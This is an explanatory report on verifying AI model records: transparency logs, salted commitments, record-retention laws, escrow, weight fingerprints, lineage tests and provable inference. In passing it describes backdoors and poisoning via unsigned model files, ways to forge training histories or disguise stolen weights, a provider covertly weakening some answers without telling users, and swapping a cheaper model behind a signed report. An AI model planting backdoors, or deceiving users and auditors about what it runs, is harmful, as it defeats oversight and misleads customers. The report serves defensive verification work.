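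Few organisations run witnesses so far, and much of the network is still being tested. Google's TrustFabric team runs witnesses for development and staging, the last stage of testing before full service, and transparency.dev lists the team's production witness as still in preparation. IPng Networks, which also operates certificate logs, has tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and promises to support it until December 2029. Its production witness has no launch date, according to IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency*. The company Geomys also runs a staging witness and warns users in *The Navigli Staging Witness* to expect bugs.

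TrustFabric has also placed 15 small devices called ArmoredWitnesses with custodians it trusts. According to transparency.dev, all 15 rely on a single organisation's reputation. The calculation above assumes that witnesses fail independently, so 15 devices with the same software and operator give much less protection than 15 separate organisations would.

A blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers extend under common rules, also lets people agree on one history, without anyone choosing witnesses. It doesn't make a false record true. Hinds and Torres-Arias explain in *sigstore, blockchain vs transparency logs* why Sigstore uses a log instead. Public blockchains usually charge fees, every signer has to guard a permanent key, and someone who gains a majority of the computing power or tokens could attack the record. Many people also reach the ledger through one company's servers, which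 brings back a central operator. Most developers therefore have good reason to prefer a witnessed log, which is free to use and has long been used on the web. A blockchain might still suit rival governments that can't agree on a set of witnesses. *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* describes a way to combine the two, with Ethereum acting as a witness for Sigstore's log.

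### Rekor and model signatures

When a developer signs a model with a short-lived Sigstore certificate, the signing program sends the details of the signature to Rekor, Sigstore's public log, and gets back an entry number and an inclusion proof. The program saves these in the signature file next to the model, as Red Hat describes, so a customer can later check the signature and the log entry together.

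The customer's software has to confirm that the log entry belongs to the file being checked. Until a fix in 2026, Sigstore's signing tool Cosign could accept a specially made signature file whose Rekor entry concerned something else, according to Vulners' *BIT-COSIGN-2026-22703 Cosign verification accepts any valid Rekor entry under certain conditions*. The log did contain the entry, but the entry gave no evidence about the customer's file.

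Rekor is also not an archive. Its second version does not store attestations, and Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* advises users to keep them with their files. If Aldane logs the March report and then loses it, the log still proves that a record with that digest existed, but nobody can recover the report from the digest.

The second version is meant to include witnessing, and Sigstore's *Releases* lists it as enabled in November 2025. Most signers don't use this version yet. Sigstore dropped a plan to make it the default because the change would disrupt users' software, which the coming move to post-quantum cryptography will disrupt again. Projects can opt in, and NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes an NVIDIA project that has. Purdue University also runs a monitor that checks that Rekor only grows, according to Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions*.

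An entry in Rekor covers only what the developer signed. Developers often sign the weights but not the templates and settings that shape a model's behaviour, and *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through those unsigned files. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that the entry identifies the signer but not the hub that supplied the download.

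*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) proposes using Rekor for all openly published models. Publishers would sign the models they upload, and a hub could make signing the default, using the login that uploading already requires. A default matters because fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face use its older, manual signing option. Customers could then check that they had received the same version as everyone else, and publishers could watch the log for models they never released. Logging adds very little work. For Llama 3.1 405B, whose files fill about 2.3 terabytes, hashing took 32 minutes, while signing and logging together took less than a second.

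Under their more ambitious proposal for datasets, a developer would publish a single digest that fixes the whole training set, and could later prove that a particular item was or was not in it without revealing the other items. The developer uses a secret key to calculate each possible item's unique place in a Merkle tree. To prove that an item is absent, the developer shows that its place is empty. In a test with 100 million items, building the tree took 96 seconds, and producing or checking a proof took a tiny fraction of a second.

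Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove that the developer trained the model on the data in the tree. The proofs also cover only exact copies. If Aldane proved that a photograph was absent, a resized version could still be in the training set, because it would have a different digest.

### Logging a secret record

Frontier developers keep many of their test reports and checkpoints secret. They can still log these records, because a log needs only a digest of each one, but a plain digest may not keep the contents secret. Suppose Aldane logs the number of critical failures in a test, a single digit, and the published SHA-256 digest begins with 4e074085. A rival can instantly hash all ten digits and see that 3 gives the matching digest. Longer reports have the same weakness if they follow a standard form and only the score is unknown.

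The remedy is to add a *salt*, a long random number that nobody can guess:

1. Aldane draws a new 256-bit salt for the record.
2. It computes H(salt, record), the digest of the salt followed by the record, and sends the result to the log.
3. It stores the record, the salt and the log's receipt.
4. When an auditor asks, Aldane hands over all three. The auditor recomputes the digest and checks the inclusion proof against a witnessed tree head.

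The published digest is a *commitment*. The rival can no longer test guesses about the record, because it would also have to guess the salt, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. Aldane can't change the record either, because it would have to find a different salt and record with the same digest.

All salts must have the same length. Otherwise Aldane could log the digest of the salt "7f" followed by "12 failures", and later claim that the salt was "7f1" and the record "2 failures". Both combinations give the same text, so they have the same digest. Each record also needs its own salt, or an auditor who received the salt for one record could use it to guess the contents of others.

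Aldane has to keep the salt as carefully as the record, because without the salt nobody can match the report to its entry. A company with a bad result might lose a salt on purpose, so an auditor should treat an entry that Aldane can't open as a missing report.

For secret files, Sigstore also lets companies replace the public log with a private timestamp service. This reveals less, but it makes it easier for a company to hide an unfavorable report. Aldane could get timestamps for two reports, one in which Heron passed and one in which it failed, and later show the auditor only the first. With a public log, the auditor would see two entries from Aldane and ask for both reports.

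That protection depends on outsiders being able to see which entries are Aldane's, so the log reveals some information even when the records stay secret. Rivals who see forty new entries in a week might infer that a release is close. If they see two test entries a few days apart, they might suspect that the first test went badly. A private log with public witnesses would still reveal the number of entries, because a tree head includes it, as the sample in Geomys' *Witness Uptime Monitoring* shows. In *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), a practitioner whose teams were trying out Rekor supported the log but wanted to be careful about who could see it and when.

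Aldane can hide most of the pattern by collecting each day's commitments in its own small Merkle tree and logging only the top digest, at the same hour every day, even if there is nothing new. Outsiders then see one entry a day. However, the log then establishes only the day of each record, and the auditor has to insist on seeing every commitment in each daily tree. Otherwise, Aldane could leave out the inconvenient ones.

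### False records and missing records

A log preserves false records as well as true ones. If Aldane's managers invent a passing result in March and log it, the witnesses will countersign the tree head, because they never look at the result. But logging the result commits the managers to it early. They can't change the March report to fit incriminating emails that an investigator finds in 2028, and a leaked copy of the real result would contradict a record with a fixed date. This helps only an investigator who has other evidence.

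Checking records before they enter the log catches some errors. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for AI models that use outside tools. The system checks each request against rules, signs it, and verifies the signature before the tool runs, then adds the accepted request to a Merkle tree. In tests with up to 50,000 requests, it rejected more than 98.7% of those that were expired, malformed, repeated or against the rules. But a false safety report from an authorised employee could meet every rule of this kind, and Jamshidi and colleagues exclude attacks by insiders.

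Missing records are harder to deal with because no proof shows that a record ought to be in the log. An inclusion proof shows only that a record is there. If Aldane never logs the March failure, the June pass appears in the log without it and every check succeeds.

The web's answer is to make an unlogged certificate useless. A certificate log returns a signed receipt for each submission, and browsers can refuse any certificate that comes without one. Laurie and colleagues expect this to give certificate issuers a strong motive to log everything. Outside testers and cloud companies could treat AI developers in the same way:

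| Entry that Aldane must log | When | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of heron-chat-4bit and version of the test | Before the test | The outside tester refuses to start |
| Commitment to the result | After the test | Outsiders see a test with no result |
| Approval for release, naming the result's entry | Before deployment | The cloud company refuses to run the model |

The first entry matters most, because Aldane makes it before anyone knows the result. If Heron then fails, the company can't hide the test, although it can still keep the score from the public. A promotion gate could check the last entry, among other things.

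The receipt from a certificate log may be only a signed promise to add the entry, so someone has to check later that the operator added it. According to Sigstore, the second version of Rekor takes a few seconds longer but returns an inclusion proof, so a tester can confirm immediately that the entry is in the log.

If receipts are required, the log's reliability also matters. Sigstore aims to keep Rekor available 99.5% of the time, which allows almost 44 hours of downtime a year. Any exception made during an outage would leave a gap that looks much like concealment. Accepting receipts from any of several logs would reduce the need for exceptions, but auditors would have to search every log.

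Having outsiders watch the log works only where someone outside Aldane can refuse to go ahead. Aldane can test its model Heron privately on its own computers, adjust it until it passes, and only then log the start of an official test. If Aldane also serves Heron from its own data centres, its managers can switch off the check that requires a receipt from the log.

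## The view that governments and independent custodians should hold copies

An auditor can tell from a public log that Aldane's March report is missing, but can't recover the report from it. Supporters of outside custody want someone Aldane doesn't control, such as a regulator or an independent archive, to hold a second copy of the report itself.

Supporters of this view argue that hardly anyone asks for Heron's test reports while Heron works well. Investigators ask for them after an accident, when the company with the only copy may have the most to gain from losing it. Honest companies lose records too. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety and Security Chapter* reproduces part of a Code of Practice that AI developers can sign under EU law. It warns that information about the run-up to a serious incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the developer learns of the incident.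 If Aldane goes bankrupt in 2029, its storage accounts may lapse, and the engineers who knew where the records were will have found other jobs.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all require developers to keep certain records, but they provide for much less outside custody than supporters of this view want. The table compares the EU's rules for general-purpose models with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amended text of the RAISE Act.

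| Rules | What the developer keeps | For how long | What it files without a request | Revisions and redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Technical documentation, including earlier versions | 10 years after release | Nothing | Update the documents and keep the old versions |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Also detailed accounts of tests and safeguards; incident records | 10 years after release; at least 5 for incidents | Full safety framework and model report; incident reports | Send new versions within 5 business days of approval, with a changelog |
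| California | Unredacted text of published documents | 5 years | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Publish a changed framework, with reasons, within 30 days; explain redactions |
| New York, from January 2027 | Same as California | 5 years | Same as California, plus ownership and contact details | Same as California |

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer must document a model's training, testing and evaluation results, and provide this documentation when the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, requests it. The Code adds the rule about earlier versions. But the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* says that developers respond to the AI Office's requests with information "in its most up-to-date form", so an official who wants last year's version would probably have to ask for it separately. Signatories also promise to protect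 the documents from "unintended alterations", but this doesn't clearly cover what Aldane's managers did, because they replaced the March report on purpose.

The Code is stricter for models with systemic risk, the most capable ones, which could cause large-scale harm. Aldane would give the AI Office a model report by the day it released Heron, with the results of every evaluation relevant to those risks. It could redact the report only where national security law required it. The office could allow a delay of up to 15 business days if Aldane was acting in good faith and sent an interim report. Each later version would need a number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. Of all the rules here, these come closest to giving a government the full safety record, but the Code is voluntary (Latham & Watkins, *EU AI Act*, 2025).

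A developer outside the EU also needs a representative inside it. Article 54 of the Act, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, requires the representative to keep the technical documentation for 10 years. The representative must be able to verify that the developer has met its duties, such as testing the model, and Friedl (2025) observes that this can require access to a wide range of internal documents. If Aldane is American, a second copy of some records will therefore exist in Europe. The representative isn't an independent custodian, though, because it acts on the developer's behalf under a written mandate, according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

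The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those employers use for hiring. INNOQ's *Article 18* gives the retention period as 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18* lists technical documentation, quality-management documents, the decisions of outside assessors and the declaration that the system complies with the law.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The Omnibus also lets smaller companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation. It did not change the record-keeping duties for general-purpose models, which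 are already in force.

California's duty to retain information applies only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and only to what they redact from documents they have to publish. The largest developers, with revenue above $500 million, must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. If Aldane publishes an honest summary of a test and redacts nothing, the law doesn't seem to require it to keep the full report. The law also doesn't specify when the five-year retention period begins.

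Enforcement is also weak. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own safety framework, but not for failing to retain a record. A developer could close this gap by promising in its framework to keep records, since breaking the promise would then be a violation. The law doesn't require developers to make this promise, but METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes a commitment to keep detailed records throughout a model's life.

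New York's amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its penalties are larger, at up to $3 million for a repeat violation, but the list of violations again leaves out failure to retain records. In both states, large developers send the government a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months by default. In California the developer can choose another schedule, but in New York the regulator has to agree to it. New York also requires incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

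The New York State Senate's earlier version of the bill was stronger on records. It required developers to keep an unredacted safety protocol, including "records and dates of any updates or revisions". The news site PYMNTS reported that developers would have kept the protocol for as long as they deployed the model plus five years, and sent redacted copies to two state bodies. The amended act drops the requirement to keep a revision history. Developers must publish their framework each time they make a material change to it, but they don't have to keep old versions online, so those versions may survive only if someone saved the web pages. The new state office can make further rules, and the act specifically allows it to consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks.

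### Keeping, filing and depositing

A *duty to retain*, such as a requirement that developers keep safety records for ten years, leaves the only copy with the developer. Under a *duty to file*, the developer must give a copy to an authority. In *escrow*, the developer deposits a copy with a neutral custodian, who releases it only under conditions agreed in advance. Software buyers have long used escrow for source code, so that they can maintain a program if its maker closes. None of the laws above requires escrow for AI records.

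An escrow agreement for Heron would have to settle what Aldane deposits and when, who can open the deposits, and who pays. Aldane's testing system could send each report to the custodian automatically, before any manager reads it, and the custodian could return a dated receipt with the report's digest. If Aldane didn't want the custodian to read its reports, it could encrypt them and give the key to a second custodian. But neither custodian would know whether an encrypted file contained a real report or random characters. To check, they would need the right to jointly open a few randomly chosen deposits.

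The three arrangements work very differently in a bankruptcy. Under a duty to retain, Heron's records would go wherever Aldane's liquidators sent them. For high-risk systems, Article 18 leaves each EU country to decide how the documents stay available if the developer or its representative goes bankrupt or closes, so the protection may vary between countries. A filed model report would survive at the AI Office, but the detailed test data behind it might not. New York requires a new disclosure statement when a model changes owner, so the state would learn who had bought Heron, but the buyer could still end up with the weights and none of the records. A custodian would have everything Aldane had deposited, provided the company had paid the fees in advance.

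In a lawsuit, the main issue is who can get the copy. Suppose a hospital sues Aldane in 2028 over harm it blames on Heron. If only Aldane has kept the records, the hospital has to ask Aldane for them and rely on its answer. Courts can punish a company for destroying evidence, but someone first has to show that the evidence existed. Filing copies with a regulator helps the regulator more than the hospital, because both states exempt incident reports and internal risk assessments from their public-records laws. An escrow agreement could include a court order among the conditions for release, and the custodian could testify about when the report arrived.

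Suppose Aldane insists that Heron passed its safety test before release, and a former employee says it failed. Under the Code, the AI Office can compare the model report it received at release with every later version to detect changes made after that date. But if Aldane released Heron in July, the office could not detect that the March report had been replaced, because it would have received its first filing after the June test. Leaving the March failure out of that filing could breach the Code's requirement to include all relevant results, but the office would need another source to discover the omission. An automatic deposit on the day of the March test would show what the original report contained.

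The employee could also be that source. California prohibits frontier developers from punishing staff responsible for handling critical safety risks when they report a violation of the law to the attorney general. A deposited copy would make the employee's account much easier to prove.

### National model registries

In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly called for a national registry of large AI models. Unlike Aldane's internal registry, a national one would let officials see which models exist and who is responsible for them. If each entry included a digest, an inspector who found a set of weights on a server could use it to look up whose they were.

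New York comes close to this, but its regulator will list companies instead of models. It will publish the names of large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, which cover their ownership, addresses and contacts. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, but the database registers products rather than weight files.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) asks how anyone could verify a registry's entries. A digest in each entry partly solves this problem for anyone who has the weights. A digest would also fit in the "model authenticity" field of the EU's documentation form, which is for evidence of a model's provenance (Dastra, *Model Documentation Form*). It helps less when customers use Heron over the internet, because they never receive the weights. An inspector would have to hash the weights on Aldane's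 servers and then establish that Aldane was using those weights to serve customers.

Checking whether an entry is true is harder. An auditor can sometimes repeat a model's compression, as Liu and Tsai did, but not its training. For test results, the Code requires at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five is often too few to expose a false report. Suppose Heron gave dangerous answers in 10% of cases and Aldane reported none. The chance that five random samples would all look safe is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With 50 samples it falls to about 0.5%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should whenever a result matters, but it would still be relying on Aldane to draw them honestly.

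A registry, like a log, contains only what developers enter in it. Governments could forbid cloud companies from running unregistered models, but the ban would not cover a model that Aldane runs on its own computers.

### Objections and replies

A government archive of unredacted safety reports would attract spies, since the reports describe how each developer's safeguards work and where they fail. To guard against this, California limits access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know, and the EU requires officials who receive model documentation to protect it with adequate cybersecurity. These legal duties don't show that any particular archive is secure.

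Filing digests instead of documents would remove most of this risk. Aldane could send the regulator a salted digest of each report, which would be almost useless to a thief, and the regulator could later demand the report itself. This would work only if the law penalised a developer that couldn't produce a matching report, and neither California's nor New York's list of penalties clearly covers that. After a bankruptcy, the digests would be useful only if someone else still had the reports, so it is better for the regulator to hold the digests and a separate custodian to hold the encrypted reports.

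Storage would cost very little, since ten thousand digests a day for ten years would fill about 1.2 gigabytes. The main expense would be staff who can understand the reports and question them. New York will charge large frontier developers for the running costs of its new office. California's law has no such charge, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

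Governments may not hire enough engineers to read the reports they receive, but an office can preserve a report without understanding it, and a dated copy that nobody has read can still reveal a later change. Unread reports are much less useful for preventing a dangerous release. New York's legislators removed a requirement for outside audits from the bill, according to MultiState, so the state's new office may have to rely on summaries that no independent party has checked.

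An outside archive, like a log, preserves false reports as well as true ones. The Code partly addresses this by asking developers to include any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality agreements, and to explain why if they used none. California and New York prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. That gives Aldane a reason to be careful, though California's maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

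Governments can be poor custodians too. An agency may lose files, or may want to protect Aldane because the agency itself uses Heron. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. Custodians in two or more countries would make it harder for any one government to suppress a report, but each extra copy could also leak.

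## The view that the model itself should be checked

Suppose Aldane says it trained Heron from scratch, when it actually fine-tuned a competitor's model. Signatures, logs and archives would preserve the false account. But someone who compared Heron's weights with the competitor's would probably discover this, because fine-tuning usually changes most weights only slightly.

Supporters of this view want to check claims about a model by examining its weights, training run or answers. Cisco points out that people can fake documentation on public hubs or remove details from it, and that often nobody verifies a developer's claim to have trained a model from scratch. Its example is Composer 2, which the coding company Cursor built partly on another developer's model, Kimi 2.5. These tests also work on models with no recorded history, including much of what is on Hugging Face.

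### Fingerprints in the weights

In 2026 Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, a free program that estimates whether two models share an origin. It works in two stages. The first compares the models' configurations, such as the number and size of their layers, without loading any weights. This settles many cases in milliseconds, but companies such as Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral build their models from the same standard parts, so two unrelated models can look alike on paper. In unclear cases the kit goes on to the second stage and compares the weights, using five signals:

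| Signal | What the kit compares | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | The geometry of the vectors that stand for pieces of text | Each training run produces its own geometry, which survives fine-tuning |
| Embedding norm distribution | The lengths of those vectors | They reflect how often words appeared in training |
| Norm layer fingerprint | The small layers that rescale values inside the network | Fine-tuning hardly changes them |
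| Layer energy profile | How the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer | It differs between training runs even when the design is the same |
| Weight-value cosine | The weights themselves, in a sample of matching layers | Models from separate training runs score close to zero |

The last signal is the easiest to calculate by hand. Suppose a model has weights 3, −1 and 2, and a fine-tuned copy has 3, −1 and 3. Multiplying the matching weights and adding the results gives 9 + 1 + 6 = 16. Dividing this by the lengths of the two vectors, √14 and √19, gives a cosine of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. A third model, trained separately, has weights −1, 1 and 2. Its products with the first model's weights add up to −3 − 1 + 4 = 0, so the cosine between the two models is 0. Real models have billions of weights, and when two models are unrelated, the positive and negative products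 largely cancel out.

The kit combines the signals into a score from 0 to 1 and treats 0.70 or more as a sign of shared origin. It ignores similarities between tokenizers because unrelated models often use the same tokenizer. A user can compare two models directly or search for a model's relatives in a database of about 150 base models.

Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and it misclassified four. It identified every ordinary fine-tuned or compressed copy, including copies that another organisation had released under a new name. All four errors involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to 4 layers or rebuilding its entire vocabulary. Cisco's description suggests that all four were related pairs the kit missed, in which case it identified 51 of the 55 related pairs and labelled no unrelated pair as related.

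That is good evidence for models that have poor records but that no one has tried to disguise. It is weaker evidence for deliberately disguised models, since Cisco's list of difficult cases doesn't mention any. A thief could reorder the units inside a network so that its weights no longer line up with the original's but it still gives the same answers. This would lower the cosine but leave the lengths of the embedding vectors unchanged. In a legal dispute, an auditor should also insist on the second stage, because anyone can copy a configuration.

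A fingerprint has to tolerate small changes to survive fine-tuning, so it can't replace a digest. A backdoor as small as the one Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted would hardly affect the score. For the same reason, an auditor couldn't use the kit to show that Aldane had released the exact checkpoint it tested.

### Showing that one model came from another

Knowing that two models share an origin doesn't establish whether one was made directly from the other or they are more distantly related, nor which was copied from which. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, try to confirm that a particular model is a fine-tuned version of another.

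Their method builds a third, artificial model from the other two. For each weight, it takes the parent's value before training, adds the parent's final value and subtracts the child's value. If a weight started at 1, reached 5 in the parent and rose to 6 in the child, the artificial model gets 1 + 5 − 6 = 0. The artificial model is therefore the untrained network minus the effect of the fine-tuning, and it should represent what the child forgot or changed.

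All three models then answer the same questions, and software turns their answers into vectors. If the child came from the parent, what it kept and what it lost should together resemble the parent's knowledge. A small network trained on known families of models combines the other two models' vectors and compares the result with the parent's. In one family of image classifiers, scores for direct parents clustered between 0.83 and 0.88, for grandparents between 0.54 and 0.57, and for unrelated models below about 0.2.

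Shang and colleagues tested the method on more than 500 image classifiers, about 200 fine-tuned image generators, and several dozen language models from Hugging Face. Each language model answered 300 prompts five times. In the Llama 3.1 family, the method identified 97% of descendants and wrongly classed 2% of unrelated models as descendants. An earlier method, Neural Phylogeny, identified 80% of descendants and misclassified 33% of unrelated models. Results were similar for five other families of language models.

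An error rate of 2% may be acceptable in a dispute over one pair of models, where a court can ask for other evidence, but it would be far too high for a search of a whole hub. Hugging Face has over two million models, and at that rate the search would wrongly flag about 40,000 of them.

The method is also weaker against distillation, in which a thief trains a new network to imitate the stolen one. When the imitation classified 65% of images correctly, compared with 90% for the original, the method detected it 76% of the time. Shang and colleagues describe this as almost perfect detection, although it misses about a quarter of such copies. When the imitation's accuracy dropped to 49%, detection fell to 36%. Heavy pruning, which deletes many of a model's weights, also hides which model a language model was derived from, but it makes the model's answers worse. A thief who knows the test questions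 can train a language model to give misleading answers, so the examiner needs to keep a fresh set of questions secret.

Shang and colleagues also assume that a trusted authority runs the test and sees the weights of both models, obtaining the suspect's through a court if necessary. For Heron, this would mean letting an outsider handle Aldane's most valuable files. The authority also needs the parent's weights from before training, a record that someone could lose or falsify. The researchers didn't have those weights for Llama 3.1, so they used the finished Llama model as the starting point and treated its fine-tuned versions as the parents. Their results for that family therefore concern descent from one fine-tuned model to the next, and are weaker evidence about tracing a model back to Llama itself.

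### Repeating parts of a training run

Fingerprints reveal little about what happened during training. *Proof-of-learning* was an early attempt to check the training itself. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the data and settings it used between them. An auditor chooses a few intervals, repeats the training in each from its starting checkpoint, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

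If Aldane saved 1,000 checkpoints and the auditor repeated the training for 10 of the intervals between them, the check would take about 1% of the computing power of the original training. It would probably expose a history that Aldane had mostly made up, but if an intruder planted a backdoor during a single interval, the auditor would have only a 1% chance of choosing that interval. Aldane would also need 140 terabytes to store 1,000 checkpoints of a 70-billion-weight model at 16 bits per weight, plus space for the extra data needed to resume training.

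Since repeated training never gives exactly the same weights, the auditor has to accept any result within a certain distance of the saved checkpoint, and a forger can exploit this tolerance. Someone who stole heron-base could start with the finished weights and invent a series of earlier checkpoints that leads up to them. The thief would then choose training examples and settings that bring each false checkpoint close enough to the next, or place the checkpoints so close together that almost any result falls within the tolerance. The forged history would pass the audit without the expense of the original training. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) cites such attacks as a reason to prefer other methods.

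*Proof-of-training-data* addresses a slightly different claim, that a developer trained a model on certain data and nothing else. Aldane would give the auditor the data in the order it was used, the training code and the checkpoints. The auditor would repeat some intervals and also look for traces of the data in the weights. Models tend to do a little better on examples they have just been trained on, and the advantage fades as training continues. If Aldane says it trained Heron on certain medical textbooks just before checkpoint 401, that checkpoint should do unusually well on them.

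Forgery becomes harder if Aldane has to fix the order of the data and the random starting weights before training begins, because it can't choose them later to fit a false history. A few hundred poisoned examples among trillions of words might still leave a trace too faint to notice. The auditor also has to see all the data, which Aldane may regard as a trade secret.

A *zero-knowledge proof* would remove that last problem, because it shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. But producing one for training is extremely slow. For logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, Chantasantitam and colleagues cite proof times of 518 to 4,200 times the original training time. If the lower figure held for a three-month training run, the proof would occupy the same computers for about 130 years. Some newer designs would prove only a random sample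 of training steps, which takes much less computation but, like proof-of-learning, could easily miss a rare change.

### What users of Claude Fable 5 were not told

Even a fully verified training history wouldn't help customers who use Heron over the internet, because they see only a name and an answer. A dispute in June 2026 over Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 showed how much can be hidden from customers in this position.

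Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 with a 319-page system card, a document about the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. On his weblog, Willison (2026) quotes a paragraph from the card about requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. When Anthropic's safeguards detected such a request, they would make the answer less useful by modifying the prompt, using steering vectors (which alter the model's internal activity as it runs) or applying a small amount of extra fine-tuning. The safeguards would not switch the user to a different model and would "not be visible to the user".

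Anthropic had therefore disclosed the policy, but in a place where few users would look, and it did not tell users when the policy was affecting them. Goldman (2026) explains in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that someone could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it. By contrast, when Fable's restrictions on cybersecurity and biology applied, users saw a notice that a less powerful model was answering instead. Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

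After strong criticism from AI researchers, including some who usually agree with Anthropic, the company apologised and promised to make the safeguards visible. It explained, in a statement Willison reproduces, that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones could be narrower and produce few false alarms. Flagged requests would now go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user would see this every time. On June 11 Anthropic also revised its *System Card* (2026), where the changelog records that an earlier version described the initial safeguards.

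Better record-keeping would not have solved this problem. The original card disclosed the policy, but even a researcher with a signed, logged and archived copy would have needed evidence about a particular answer to know whether it came from Fable at full strength.

### Evidence from the hardware

A *trusted execution environment*, an area of a processor isolated from the rest of the computer, can provide such evidence with fairly little overhead. When it starts, the hardware hashes the software inside, which can then hash the model. The processor signs a report of both hashes, and a customer compares the model's hash with the expected one, much as they would with a signed manifest.

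Chantasantitam and colleagues explain that these reports describe the environment at the start and can miss what happens later. An attacker who exploits a software bug could replace the weights in memory after the measurement, or make the program take a different path. If the server holds several models, the attacker could also interfere with the part that chooses between them. For example, if Aldane ran heron-chat-4bit beside a smaller, cheaper model, heron-mini, the signed report could correctly list both files while heron-mini answered every question addressed to Heron.

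In November 2026 Chantasantitam and colleagues presented EVOLVE, a system that watches the program while it runs. It works roughly as follows:

1. Before deployment, a tool adds a check to nearly every instruction that writes to memory and to every jump whose destination is decided while the program runs.
2. When a customer asks for Heron, a small monitor stores the request and sets a flag to 1.
3. As the program runs, the monitor checks that only Heron's code, or shared code working for Heron, writes to the space reserved for the answer.
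4. If any other code tries to write there, the monitor sets the flag to 0.
5. The processor signs a report that covers the request, the answer and the flag.

If heron-mini supplied the answer, the customer would see a 0. With the checks, requests took 1.07 times as long on average for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. Both kinds of model are tiny compared with a language model, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much EVOLVE would slow Heron down.

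The customer has to trust the maker of the processor and know what the measured code does, because an accurate report is not much use if the code it describes is designed to deceive. EVOLVE also excludes physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. Excluding physical attacks matters little if a well-guarded cloud company owns the machines, but it matters much more if Aldane serves Heron from its own data centre and Aldane's management is suspected of cheating, because Aldane's staff have physical access to the machines.

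### A proof for each reply

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, published on November 2, 2026, introduced a method that doesn't depend on trusted hardware. Anthropic developed the prototype, FlashProve, with collaborators from institutions including MIT, the Swiss university EPFL and the cryptography company StarkWare. The provider publishes a commitment to one exact set of weights, then produces a proof for each reply that those weights generated it. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

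Proofs like this are practical because checking a calculation can be much easier than repeating it. Language models spend most of their effort multiplying grids of numbers. Suppose a provider reports this result:

```
weights     input      result
 1  2        5  6      19  22
 3  4   ×    7  8   =  43  50
```

The customer picks two random numbers, say 1 and 2, and uses them to combine the columns of the result: 19 + 2×22 = 63 and 43 + 2×50 = 143. Doing the same to the input gives 5 + 2×6 = 17 and 7 + 2×8 = 23. Multiplying those by the weights gives 17 + 2×23 = 63 and 3×17 + 4×23 = 143, the same two numbers as before. If the provider had used 5 instead of 4 in the weights, the second row of its result would be 50 and 58, and the customer would get 166 instead of 143. For grids with 1,000 rows and columns, the full calculation takes a billion multiplications and the check takes three million.

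The provider must not know the random numbers in advance. If it knew they would be 1 and 2, it could report a false second row of 45 and 49, which also gives 143. FlashProve is much more elaborate than this example, partly because the customer never sees the weights, but it has to prevent the same trick. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes how it uses hash functions to turn an exchange of challenges and answers into a single proof. Each challenge comes from a hash of what the provider has already fixed, so the provider can't adjust its work to suit the challenge. Anthropic expects this construction to resist quantum computers.

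The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters that uses about 17 billion of them for each token, a short piece of text. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives these results for a single H100 graphics processor:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Commitment to the weights | About 39 minutes, for roughly 16 million requests |
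| Speed of proving | About 110 tokens per second |
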